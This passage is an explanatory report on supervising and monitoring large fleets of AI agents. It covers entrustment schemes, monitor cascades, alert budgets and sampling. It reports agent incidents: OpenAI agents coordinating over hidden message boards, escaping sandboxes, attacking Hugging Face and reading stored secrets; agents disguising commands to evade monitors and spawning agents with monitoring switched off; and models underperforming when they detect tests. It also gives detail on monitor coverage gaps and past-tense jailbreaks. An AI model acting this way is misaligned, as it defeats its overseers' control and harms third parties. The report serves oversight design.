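Using several models reduces shared errors less than the number of models suggests. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) had five models classify software and estimated a correlation of about 0.52 between their answers, which makes the five worth about 1.6 independent ones. This correlation probably overstates their shared errors, because models also agree when they are all correct.

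### What a clean record proves

Suppose 1,000 agents do one job each without a serious failure. If their failures were independent, the operator could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 3 / 1,000, or 0.3%. This shortcut is known as the rule of three.

Kaur warns against replacing 1,000 with 20, which would raise the limit to 15%, because the effective sample size describes how much an average varies and isn't a real count of trials. A better method is a beta-binomial model, which allows for days when the whole fleet performs better or worse than usual. With r = 0.05, it gives a limit of about 4%, well below 15% but still 13 times the figure the operator would have quoted.

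Even the 4% figure applies only to conditions the agents have worked in. A fleet of 1,000 agents that mishandle severe storms will build up 83 years of combined experience in one calm month without revealing the fault. An engineer who has worked through five winters may know more about storms than anyone could learn from the fleet's record. When a supplier cites a million completed jobs as proof that its fleet is reliable, the operator should ask how many different situations those jobs covered.

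### When a new model replaces the whole workforce

An operator that moves its fleet to a new model changes every agent at once. This is like a hospital replacing all its resident doctors overnight and letting the new ones keep the old ones' permissions. The new model may be better on average but worse at one dangerous task.

A sign-off should therefore name both the task and the model version, and changes to the agent's instructions or tools should trigger at least a partial retest. The Singapore report similarly asks model developers to signal material changes so that operators can recheck their agents.

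The evidence may go out of date before the operator has collected it. The table uses Kaur's figures for how many independent jobs must be completed without a serious failure to rule out a given failure rate, at the usual 5% risk of error. It assumes that the operator has 20 suitable jobs a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Jobs needed | Time at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 months |
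| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 years |

New models arrive every few months, so each version is replaced before live work alone can rule out its rarest failures. The operator could keep a version longer but miss improvements, or rely more on simulation. It could also give the new model to a few agents first, although evidence would then build up even more slowly.

### Speed, uneven skill and duty

An air traffic instructor can follow a trainee because both work at human speed, but an AI agent may finish ten steps before its supervisor has read the first. During a probation period, the operator can make the agent pause for review after each step, though this gives up much of the time saved. The delay matters less when heavy equipment or a crew on site sets the pace of the job.

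Agents' skills are also more uneven than people's. Supervisors reasonably assume that a resident who handles a difficult case can handle a similar easy one. Kaur cites attacks in which models that refuse a harmful request comply once somebody rewrites it in the past tense. An employee who understood the rule against such requests wouldn't make that mistake. Testers therefore need to vary the wording and circumstances of a task, and a pass on one task shouldn't count towards another.

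Professional duty is harder to replace. A controller who conceals an error can lose her licence and livelihood, neither of which an agent has. Supervisors also rely on trainees to be candid, but Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on tests they detect. If an agent behaves differently when it detects a test, its probation record is a poor guide to its later work. People also behave better when observed, and hiding test jobs in the ordinary workload would help supervisors assess both. An operator can, however, revoke an agent's permissions instantly, without a disciplinary hearing.

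Responsibility has to stay with people, and calling an agent an employee may make this less clear. Krass, writing for an MIT research institute, describes an experiment on this question led by Emma Wiles of Boston University. According to Success, a business magazine, 1,261 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing planted errors. The researchers attributed the documents to an unnamed AI tool, a human colleague called Alex or an AI team member called Alex-3.

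BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports that managers caught 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. The share of responsibility the managers placed on individuals fell by 9 percentage points, and the share they placed on the AI rose by 8.

The 18% figure should be read with caution. Success reports that differences across the full sample were small, with a sharp change only among managers whose companies already treat AI as an employee. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone* reports that about 31% of participants said theirs did. The researchers counted 813 responses as reliable, so if the same share applies to those, the sharp change was measured in roughly 80 people per group. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the work wasn't an indictment of AI in the workplace and that firms should define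 agents' roles clearly. His advice is compatible with using a hospital's methods of supervision without its job titles.

### An entrustment scheme for electricity switching

Switching means opening and closing the switches on an electricity network, for example to route power around a damaged cable. A wrong step can black out a hospital or make a line live while a crew is repairing it. The scheme below adapts medical entrustment for an operator that wants agents to plan and carry out this work. Its thresholds are illustrative.

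| Level | What the agent may do | Evidence needed to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Switch a simulated network | 3,000 different jobs with no dangerous step, including storms and false sensor readings |
| Advice | Draft plans for real jobs, which an engineer compares with her own | 300 jobs with no dangerous step, across every type of district |
| Prior approval | Operate one switch at a time after an engineer agrees | 1,000 jobs with no dangerous proposal, including any that the engineer stopped |
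| Supervision by exception | Reroute power alone where no crew is working and no customer should lose supply | No higher level; an engineer reviews a random tenth of the jobs |

A named engineer signs each promotion. The entry lists the task, the model version, the agent's instructions and tools, the conditions covered and an expiry date. Energising a line where people may be working always requires confirmation from the crew and a lock that the agent can't operate, however good the agent's track record.

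The simulated jobs have to differ from one another. If the operator ran 300 jobs ten times each, and r were 0.63 between runs of the same job, the 3,000 runs would give only as much information as about 450 independent ones. Mustahsan and colleagues likewise show that a fixed testing budget gives a more precise average when testers spread it over more tasks. Some repetition is still useful for checking whether the agent is consistent.

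At the approval level, 1,000 jobs without a recorded problem are weak evidence that an agent is reliable, unless the engineer who reviews its proposals also catches most of the wrong ones that the operator plants as tests.

Several events would send the agents back a level or more:

- One dangerous step by any copy returns every copy to prior approval until engineers find the cause.
- A new model version starts again in simulation.
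- New instructions or tools mean repeating the simulation and advice levels.
- Conditions outside the sign-off, such as an unusually severe storm, restore prior approval until they end.
- Three months without this kind of job returns the agents to advice, because the network may have changed.

The first rule would be unfair to people. A hospital doesn't put all its residents under direct supervision because one of them made a mistake. But when one copy of an agent makes a mistake, the other copies are likely to share the fault that caused it.

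The live stages would take 65 days at 20 jobs a day. If an engineer spends 30 minutes on each comparison and ten on each approval, they would also take about 317 hours of her time, or eight working weeks, for every model version. That is a lot of time for a single agent, but it may be little time per agent for a fleet, since one sign-off covers every copy that does the same task in the same conditions, whether there are 50 or 1,000. Even so, 1,000 jobs without a failure only rule out a failure rate above 0.3%, and only if the jobs are independent, which is why the last level excludes the most dangerous work.

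### Digital employees at a bank

BNY, a large American bank, is one of the closest published examples of a company managing AI agents like staff. *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (Picker and Shah, 2026) reports that the bank had 134 "digital employees" in February. Business Chief's *BNY CEO* gives the number as 140 and says that each has a human manager who oversees its work and reviews its performance.

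One of these agents handles clients' questions about payments. It collects records from several systems and drafts a reply, which a manager reviews, so it is still at roughly the apprentice stage that Jones described. The bank's arrangement is closer to line management than to the scheme above, in which permission depends on the task and the model version.

The reported results are good but mostly concern speed. Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses, says payment checks that took five or six minutes now take under 30 seconds, and open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. The drop in open investigations could mean fewer errors or just faster handling of the same number, and neither figure is a failure rate.

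Picker and Shah report that the bank's head of payment operations oversees nine digital employees. She also oversees thousands of people, so the ratio of nine agents to one manager understates her supervisory workload.

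## What would it take to monitor thousands of agents at once?

Monitoring thousands of agents at once would take software that checks nearly everything they do, and enough people to judge what the software flags. The hard part is flagging few enough cases for people to read. In the example below, one automated monitor for a 10,000-agent fleet creates 168 hours of review work a day. A second filter cuts this to under 10 hours but discards some of the real problems.

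Suppose the mobile operator now has 10,000 agents, and at two in the morning one of them lowers a mast's transmitting power. A register identifies the agent, and a log records what it did. A filter that takes little compute screens the change and, if anything looks unusual, passes it to an AI monitor, a model that reads other agents' records. If the monitor also flags the change, a person reviews the case and decides what to do.

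### The register and the log

The register lists every agent with its model version, instructions and permissions, the person responsible for it and the people allowed to stop it. Each agent also needs its own login. If all 10,000 share one, the log records only that "network automation" changed the mast. A register is easy to set up but hard to keep accurate, because agents can start other agents. Keeping it accurate is even harder when agents from several companies work together. Reid and colleagues list identity standards for agents among the things researchers and standards bodies have not yet supplied.

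The register also misses any agent that nobody entered. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's reading of Anthropic's own account, describes an employee whose AI use fell outside the company's logging. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of some old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were missing. It believes that agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

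A useful log records what led to the final command as well as the command itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* lists the original instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, and each tool call and its result. For the mast, that would include the alarm that started the job and the readings the agent looked at before it changed the power.

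Srikumar and Nguyen warn that logging everything becomes impractically expensive. The cost depends a lot on how the operator records each action. If each of the fleet's two million daily actions takes up 50 kilobytes in the log, six months of logs come to about 18 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive. But if every entry repeats everything the agent has read so far that day, the total is about 100 times larger. Srikumar and Nguyen also point out that the data is often split among several companies that don't share it, which is a harder problem than storage.

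Logs can stop without anyone noticing. For 11 months up to April 2026, Anthropic's contractors used its models without the filters that block help with biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. An operator could guard against this by sending a known bad action through the system every day and checking that it triggers an alert.

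### A cheap filter first

Having a capable model read two million actions a day is expensive, so designers usually run a cheaper check first. The best public cost figures come from chatbots. Anthropic screens conversations with its Claude models for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its paper *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of this screening added 23.7% to computing costs, while the latest adds about 1%.

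Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe how the company got there. In an intermediate version, a small model read everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to a model roughly three times as expensive. If it costs 1 to have the larger model read everything, then

average cost = cheap filter + share passed on × larger model = 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43

The small model now accounted for about three-quarters of the remaining computation, so the researchers replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no computation and detects some things that a separate model misses. The final system used less than one-fortieth of the computation needed for one classifier to read every conversation in full. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a similar pattern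 in other research, where such two-stage systems kept most of a language model's accuracy with little more computation than a probe.

The first stage can flag too readily, because a false alarm there only triggers a check by the second stage. The whole system's refusals of harmless requests fell from 0.38% of traffic to 0.05%.

An operator shouldn't expect to monitor its agents with only 1% extra computing, though. Anthropic's classifiers look for a few forbidden subjects, while an operator's monitor would have to catch errors such as a wrong antenna setting, which can look just like a right one. For comparison, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing for OpenAI's stricter safety monitoring at 20% during development. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which a phone company that rents its model won't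 normally have. The company could ask its supplier to run the probe, or use fixed rules instead, such as flagging any power change at a mast that serves a hospital.

If the cheap filter lets a harmful action through, no later stage will see it, apart from any random checks.

### Reading the whole job

The AI monitor reads the log and judges whether the action fits the task. It has to look at the whole trajectory as well as the single action. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would have approved. For example, an agent might lower the power of one mast after another, each by a permitted amount, until a whole valley has no signal.

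Reading whole trajectories takes more compute than reading single actions. If a monitor rereads the day's record after each of an agent's 200 actions, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 200, or 20,100 actions' worth of text, about 100 times as much as reading each action once. Rereading after every 20 actions reduces this to 1,100, or 5.5 times as much, but a harmful sequence can then run for up to 20 actions before the monitor sees it. Models can also reuse computation from text they have already read. Cunningham and colleagues credit this with making continuous checks practical for conversations.

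A monitor's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per trajectory. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one action in about 18% of harmless 200-action trajectories (1 − 0.999^200).

### Twenty harmful actions among two million

Suppose that 1 in 100,000 actions is harmful, or 20 a day. The automated monitoring described so far catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The operator then adds a second filter, perhaps a different model that examines each alert more slowly. This filter keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones.

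| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Time to review at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the fleet does | 20 | 1,999,980 | About 167,000 hours |
| Flagged by the monitor | 18 | About 2,000 | 168 hours |
| Left after the second filter | About 16 | About 100 | Under 10 hours |

With the monitor alone, 21 people would spend an eight-hour day reading alerts, and only about one alert in 112 would be real. The second filter reduces the alerts to about 116, of which one in seven is real, but the system as a whole then catches 81% of the harmful actions instead of 90%.

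Reviewers will miss some of the true alerts that reach them, as people do when they look for rare faults. If they recognise 80% of them, the share caught falls to about 65%, or 13 of the 20. The estimate of five minutes per alert may also be too low. At half an hour each, reviewing the filtered alerts would take 58 hours of work a day.

In a laboratory test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions, 99.9% of this monitor's alerts would be correct, compared with 0.9% in the fleet. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that benchmarks in general make monitors look better than they would in real use, because benchmarks contain far more harm. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for the false-alarm rate on ordinary work.

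The assumed 0.1% is plausible. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety-testing organisation Apollo Research, notes that Anthropic's monitor flags one or two in every thousand transcripts of its internal agents. But Anthropic's later filtering is much stricter than the example's. As noted earlier, only about one flag in 2,000 reaches a person, while the example keeps about one in 17. Anthropic says it hasn't extensively evaluated the steps in which models summarise the flags and people review them, so outsiders can't tell how many real problems are missed there.

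### Fewer alerts without a second filter

The operator could also start from the number of alerts its staff can read and work backwards:

false-alarm rate allowed = alerts people can read / harmless actions

If reviewers can read 120 false alerts a day and the agents take 2,000,000 harmless actions a day, the monitor can flag at most 0.006% of those actions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats this rate as a budget. The operator picks the alarm threshold that catches the most harm without exceeding it. This can fail if the monitor's scores are too coarse. Suppose a monitor rates actions from 1 to 10 and gives a 10 to 0.02% of the harmless ones. Even if the operator flags only the tens, reviewers get 400 false alerts a day.

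A budget for the whole fleet can also hide a high rate of false alarms in one part of it. If storm-repair agents take 1% of the actions and the monitor wrongly flags 0.3% of those, these false alarms fill 60 of the 120 places in the budget. Reviewers may then start dismissing storm-repair alerts without checking them, though these are probably the alerts that matter most.

Srikumar and Nguyen suggest monitoring more heavily where the stakes are higher. Suppose the operator classes 5% of actions as dangerous, such as anything that touches emergency calls, and monitors only those. False alerts fall to about 100 a day, as they did with the second filter. If two of the 20 harmful actions are wrongly classed as routine, the monitor still catches about 16, the same number as the second filter. The result depends on how well the operator identifies the dangerous actions.

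Another option is to sort the alerts without discarding any. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) uses its second stage only to decide which alerts people should look at first, and leaves the monitor's original decisions unchanged. Reviewers would read about the same number of alerts on a normal day, but on a quiet day they could work further down the list.

### What control rooms have learned about alarms

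Oil refineries and chemical plants had this problem decades ago, when computerised controls made it easy to attach an alarm to nearly everything. EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, recommends that each operator position average less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, or about 144 a day. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) found that about a third of 37 operator consoles met this standard. Roughly another quarter had one or two alarms every ten minutes, which EEMUA calls manageable.

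Many plants take their alarm targets from EEMUA or two similar standards, according to the magazine Chemical Engineering. An example table in *Alarm management by numbers*, from the control-system vendor Emerson, sets a looser target of under 288 alarms a day and calls for action above 432. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the chemical engineers' professional body IChemE, describes more than ten alarms in ten minutes as a flood, which lasts until the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

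The monitor alone would produce 14 alerts every ten minutes, putting a single reviewer in a permanent alarm flood. The second filter would reduce the rate to about 0.8 alerts every ten minutes, just within EEMUA's recommendation.

A plant alarm usually concerns one known measurement, such as the level in a tank, and the operator often has a prepared response. An agent's alert takes more reading. If each alert took five minutes to review, Emerson's 288 a day would fill the whole day. The 116 in the example would fill about 40% of it, so one reviewer on duty at all times could handle them. The unfiltered load would need ten reviewers on duty at once to keep each one busy no more than 70% of the time.

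Those averages apply only when alerts arrive evenly. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at a company whose staff read about 50 a week. At that pace, reading them all would take nearly two years. Staff would surely speed up in an emergency, and many of the flags would be about the same fault, but few teams could read them all in a day.

### What random checks can find

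An operator might think of skipping the monitor and having people check a random 1% of actions. That would be 20,000 actions a day, or 1,667 hours of reading, about ten times as much work as the monitor's alerts. It would also probably find nothing, since the chance that the sample includes even one of the 20 harmful actions is

1 − 0.99^20 = 18%

Software can do the reading more cheaply, but the odds don't improve. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors reads only 0.2% of some internal traffic in which models use tools. A sample that small would have about a 4% chance of including any of the 20. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that network-security teams also sample, sometimes logging one packet of data in 1,000. That works well for detecting an attack that sends thousands of packets, but an agent may do harm with a single command.

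Random checks are much better at ruling out common faults. If people check 3,000 randomly chosen actions and find nothing wrong, the operator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 are faulty, by the rule of three described earlier. The checks take 250 hours but don't have to be done daily. They would miss the 20 harmful actions, because a rate of 1 in 1,000 would allow 2,000 a day. Lowering the limit to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean checks, or 25,000 hours.

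However, suppose the agents all tend to set antennas slightly wrong, and the monitor has the same tendency and classifies the settings as normal. If this affects 1% of actions, the sample should contain about 30 of these errors, and a careful engineer will notice them even though the monitor can't.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends checking some unflagged cases to estimate what the monitor misses. In the example, the best place to look is among the alerts that the second filter discarded. About two of these 1,900 alerts are real problems, or roughly one in 1,000, compared with about one in a million among the actions that the monitor never flagged. Checking a tenth of the discarded alerts takes 16 hours a day and finds a missed problem about every five or six days. To estimate the fleet's overall fault rate, the operator must then weight each group by its share of the fleet's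 actions, because otherwise the discarded alerts will make the estimate far too high.

### From an alert to a decision

If the alert about the mast reaches an engineer, they have to decide whether to leave the change alone, undo it or stop the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests that the message should name what is at stake, ask a question the engineer can answer in one line, list the options and recommend one. It should also explain why the system can't decide alone. For example, "Agent 4127 cut power at a mast near the hospital. Restore it?" is easier to act on than a risk score of 0.87.

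Somebody also has to decide what the agent may do while it waits for the engineer's answer. If it keeps working, it may have changed six more masts by then, and undoing the first change may no longer be safe.

The response to an incident can be slow even when detection is quick. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began to review the case three minutes later, but the run didn't end until two and a half hours after that. In a critical system, harm could easily occur in less time.

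A monitor that acts by itself doesn't have to wait for a person. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to break out of a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before the model can carry it out, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task is important because, as Pistillo and colleagues note, if only the action is blocked, the agent can keep looking for a way round.

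Automatic blocking also turns every false alarm into an interruption. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the monitor in the example would wrongly stop 2,000 jobs a day, some of them repairs to masts that people need. The operator would do better to reserve blocking for actions that it can't undo and have the monitor flag the rest. As a middle course, OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents pauses the session, and the user can let the agent continue if the alarm was false.

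### OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI gave the most detailed public account so far of monitoring a large working fleet. A capable model, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the full records of the company's internal coding agents, including their reasoning, and covered 99.9% of the traffic. Over five months it processed tens of millions of trajectories and produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. That is about seven a day, which a small team could investigate properly.

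The company said it had found agents that disguised commands to get past monitors and agents that tried to upload files to the public internet, but no deliberate sabotage.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the trajectories went to people. Such a low figure could mean that the agents rarely misbehave, that the monitor sorts cases very well, or that it misses a lot of misbehavior. The number of alerts isn't enough to tell which.

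The missing 0.1% may also matter more than it looks. It would come to at least 10,000 trajectories, which OpenAI said came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. Anthropic's deleted jobs came from this kind of gap. Anthropic's near-complete coverage applies to its most-used internal platform, while ai.rud.is lists other traffic that a monitor samples at 25%, 0.2% or as little as 0.02%. Agents can also create gaps. Pistillo and colleagues report that some agents at OpenAI have started other agents with monitoring turned off. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, partly to extend its monitoring.

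Both companies own the models, the computers and the logs, and their agents mostly write code. A hospital that rents agents from three suppliers would find the same coverage much harder to achieve.

### Can one model be trusted to watch another?

A monitor built on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots, or even cooperate with them. A second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two monitors that each catch 90% of problems would together catch 99% if their misses were independent. If the second misses half of what the first misses, they catch 95%, and if it misses everything the first misses, they catch only 90%. False alerts could nearly double in all three cases.

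OpenAI's approach is to run several monitors, including older models, over the same records. It also prefers to use its strongest model, because the misbehaviour it has seen so far comes from agents too eager to finish a task, not from agents working together. That preference seems reasonable for now, but the evidence for it comes from the monitors themselves. Random checks by people provide separate evidence, at least about common faults.

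AI monitors also rely heavily on agents' written reasoning. An agent that writes "I'll split this command so the scanner doesn't notice" is easy to catch. Future models may reason in ways that people and monitors can't read, and Reid and colleagues warn that some oversight techniques depend on features of current models that may not last. After reviewing one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, recommended that the company look more deeply into reasoning that hides its purpose. Operators would still have the log of actions, which would show the mast's new power setting whatever the agent wrote about it, but they would find it harder to tell whether the change was a mistake or the first step of something worse.

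Others would rather restrict what agents can do than monitor them. Restrictions can't cover failures that nobody predicted, but they reduce the amount of monitoring needed. For example, if agents can't access emergency-call routing, nobody has to read alerts about it.

Privacy is a harder problem. A log detailed enough to show that an agent gave the wrong dose also contains the patient's records, so the monitor and its reviewers get access to them too. Keeping logs for longer helps catch misuse that shows up only across many requests. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days for that reason, according to ai.rud.is, although some customers had chosen to have nothing kept. Srikumar and Nguyen want an industry-wide log format with limits on content, access and storage time built in from the start. A hospital could also give the first filter only activity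 data, such as an agent opening 400 patient files in an hour, and reveal the contents only if a reviewer needs them, but that filter would miss the wrong dose.

Finally, nearly all the results in this field come from companies reporting on themselves, though outsiders have begun to check. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from one of its models was very low, but called several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found new weaknesses, only some of which the company has fixed. Apollo has planted failures in real agent records to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automatic reviewers miss. But the trust overseeing Anthropic can demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports and hasn't done so, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters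 off*.

Nobody has published a similar test of the people who read the alerts. Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws across all of a fleet's work and counting how many get past both the monitors and the reviewers. If the operator in the example planted 100 harmful actions, about 81 should reach a person and about 65 should end in the right decision. If only 30 ended in the right decision, the monitoring would be much weaker than the calculation suggests. The operator could then compare the number that reached a person with the number decided correctly to see whether the software or the people missed more.

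## Can people detect and stop a failure that spreads across a fleet?

People can detect and stop a failure that spreads across a fleet, but in the best-documented case they did so late. OpenAI staff saw warning signs more than six weeks before hundreds of the company's agents broke into another firm in July 2026, and took another week to recognise the agents as their own. In September, after OpenAI tightened its rules, an alarm reached a person within 15 minutes, but stopping a single agent took about two and a half hours more.

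### Three ways to fail together

Copies of one AI agent can fail together because they share a fault, just as computers running the same software can. On 19 July 2024, the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but that didn't fix the computers that had already crashed, and staff at hospitals and airlines had to repair many of them by hand.

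A shared trigger is an outside event that sets off many agents at once, even if each one responds as its designers intended. During the San Francisco power cut, for example, dark traffic lights led many Waymo cars to request help at the same time.

Agents can also influence one another. In May 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages, and in July hundreds joined an attack that a few had started. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they joined gradually.

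Supervisors have a chance to contain a failure that spreads gradually, but they may not have one when agents share a fault. Suppose one agent starts doing something harmful and the number of agents doing it doubles every 20 minutes. A supervisor who stops the fleet after 15 minutes has one or two agents to deal with, but one who stops it after 2 hours 40 minutes has 256. A shared fault can affect all 1,000 agents from the start, so trying each update on ten agents first helps more than reacting quickly afterwards.

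| Type of failure | What links the agents | What to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fault | The same model, instructions or tool | Every agent with the faulty version |
| Shared trigger | The same outside event | The actions it sets off, until the event passes |
| Influence | Messages, files or a shared service | The channel, and every agent that used it |

One incident can combine a shared fault, a shared trigger and communication between agents. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded its agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways, which is a shared fault. The shared trigger was a set of test questions that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the questions that the agents discussed with each other.

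Checking agents one by one can miss a failure of this kind. Suppose that in a fleet of 1,000, about one agent an hour normally saves a file in an odd place. If agents did this independently, eight or more would do it in the same hour only about once in 11 years. Eight odd files in an hour therefore deserve an alarm, even if none of them would on its own. (Real false alarms would be more frequent, because a harmless software update can make many agents do something odd together.)

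### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in a research environment with restricted network access. It had left out some of the safeguards it uses for customers so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the incident gives the dates.

| Date | What staff could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some unauthorised internet access | Training and testing continued |
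| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Heavy agent traffic had brought down a shared service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They rebuilt the service, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its own data |
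| 19–20 July | Another alert led back to the tests | Staff began stopping them and recognised OpenAI's agents as the attackers |

The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings, and the dates support that. The June responders had already found the message board. Stopping the test would presumably have done little harm beyond delaying some results.

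The July responders did more, taking the service offline, revoking the agents' credentials and removing known weaknesses. But their leaders didn't know about the message board or why it mattered, and they seem to have treated the problem mainly as a break-in to one service. Within about a day of the tests resuming, the agents were back on the internet, and they soon had a new message board.

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later examined the period from 7 to 13 July. According to Forlini, they counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged about 70,000 messages on the message board, and about 700 that took part in the attack.

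Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face overcame the attack only because many of the agents ceased to exist. The investigators couldn't determine why, but they thought OpenAI had probably ended those agents' tests without realising what the agents were doing, which would mean that the most effective stop in the episode was accidental.

OpenAI already had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning, but its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that it didn't run them on these tests. Some agents described the attack as unethical in their written reasoning and left the group. A monitor could have passed that reasoning on to a person during the attack. Hugging Face's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that constantly checking agents' logs sounded like "101 of agent monitoring". The criticism is fair, although he isn't a neutral judge.

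The incident can't show how often deployed agents would behave this way. OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for customers, and its own early results showed that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. The incident is better evidence of how people can fail to connect the signs of a problem. A bank could also have one team that notices strange messages, another that repairs a failed server, and nobody who connects the two.

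### From the alarm to the last agent

On 19 July, the alert came at 12:03 UTC and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Operators should therefore keep their alarms and stop controls out of their agents' reach.

Stopping the agents completely took much longer. OpenAI reported that all work with that family of models had stopped by 23 July, but on 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found another version with little traffic and shut that down too. The company knew which models it wanted to stop, but apparently had no complete list of where they were running.

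### Telling the people affected

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, and the public learned of OpenAI's role a day later. The Australian public waited longer to learn that OpenAI's models had disrupted a government website in a case involving Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* dates OpenAI's disclosure to a few days before 25 September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that the activity OpenAI had reported up to then all took place by 20 July. So about two months or more passed between the disruption and the public disclosure.

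That gap contains both the time OpenAI took to discover what its agents had done and the time it then took to tell others. Better monitoring shortens only the first. The second matters a great deal to a health insurer, which can't look for damage from an intrusion that it hasn't heard about. (The Australian government may have known before the public did.)

The law may not require prompt notice either. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that developers' duty under EU law to report serious incidents with the most powerful models applies once a model is on the market. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only. An operator of a critical system could close this gap in its contracts, for example by requiring suppliers to report any unauthorised access within 24 hours.

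### OpenAI's new rules as a specification

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out new response rules on 18 August, and the technical report added to them eight days later. Together, these rules form a specification that other operators could copy or improve.

| Part | OpenAI's commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Monitor all training and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by the stronger Astra models | Less capable models |
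| Notice | Aim to notify staff within 30 minutes after monitoring surfaces a concern | How long monitoring takes to surface it |
| Paging | Page staff at any hour for the most severe alerts | How many people are on call |
| Pause | Expect staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | How long the pause takes to carry out |
| Halting whole classes of work | Build tools that stop work by workload, type of agent or type of test | When the tools will be ready |
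| No reply | Work on ending tests automatically if nobody answers a page | How long to wait for an answer |

In the terms used earlier, the total delay is

time to stop = time to surface + time to notify + time to decide + time to carry out

The commitments limit the two middle terms to 30 minutes each but set no limit on the first and last, so an operator that copied the rules exactly could still take all day.

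Pausing by default is probably the biggest improvement. On 27 June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, if OpenAI had rated the alert severe enough, staff would have had to show that it was false before continuing the test, and they had just confirmed that the activity was real.

The rules were seriously tested on 20 September, when an agent in training reached the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. This appears to be the slow stop that Pistillo and colleagues describe, in which a person saw the alert within minutes but the run went on for about two and a half hours. According to *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026), the run should have stopped automatically, but staff had to end it by hand. Notification was well within the limit, but the pause was about two hours late, assuming the alert counted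 as one of the most severe.

The agent seems to have done little harm. It sent at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France. Still, Kahn takes the escape as a sign that the August improvements were not enough, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models.

### Would the new monitoring have caught the July attack?

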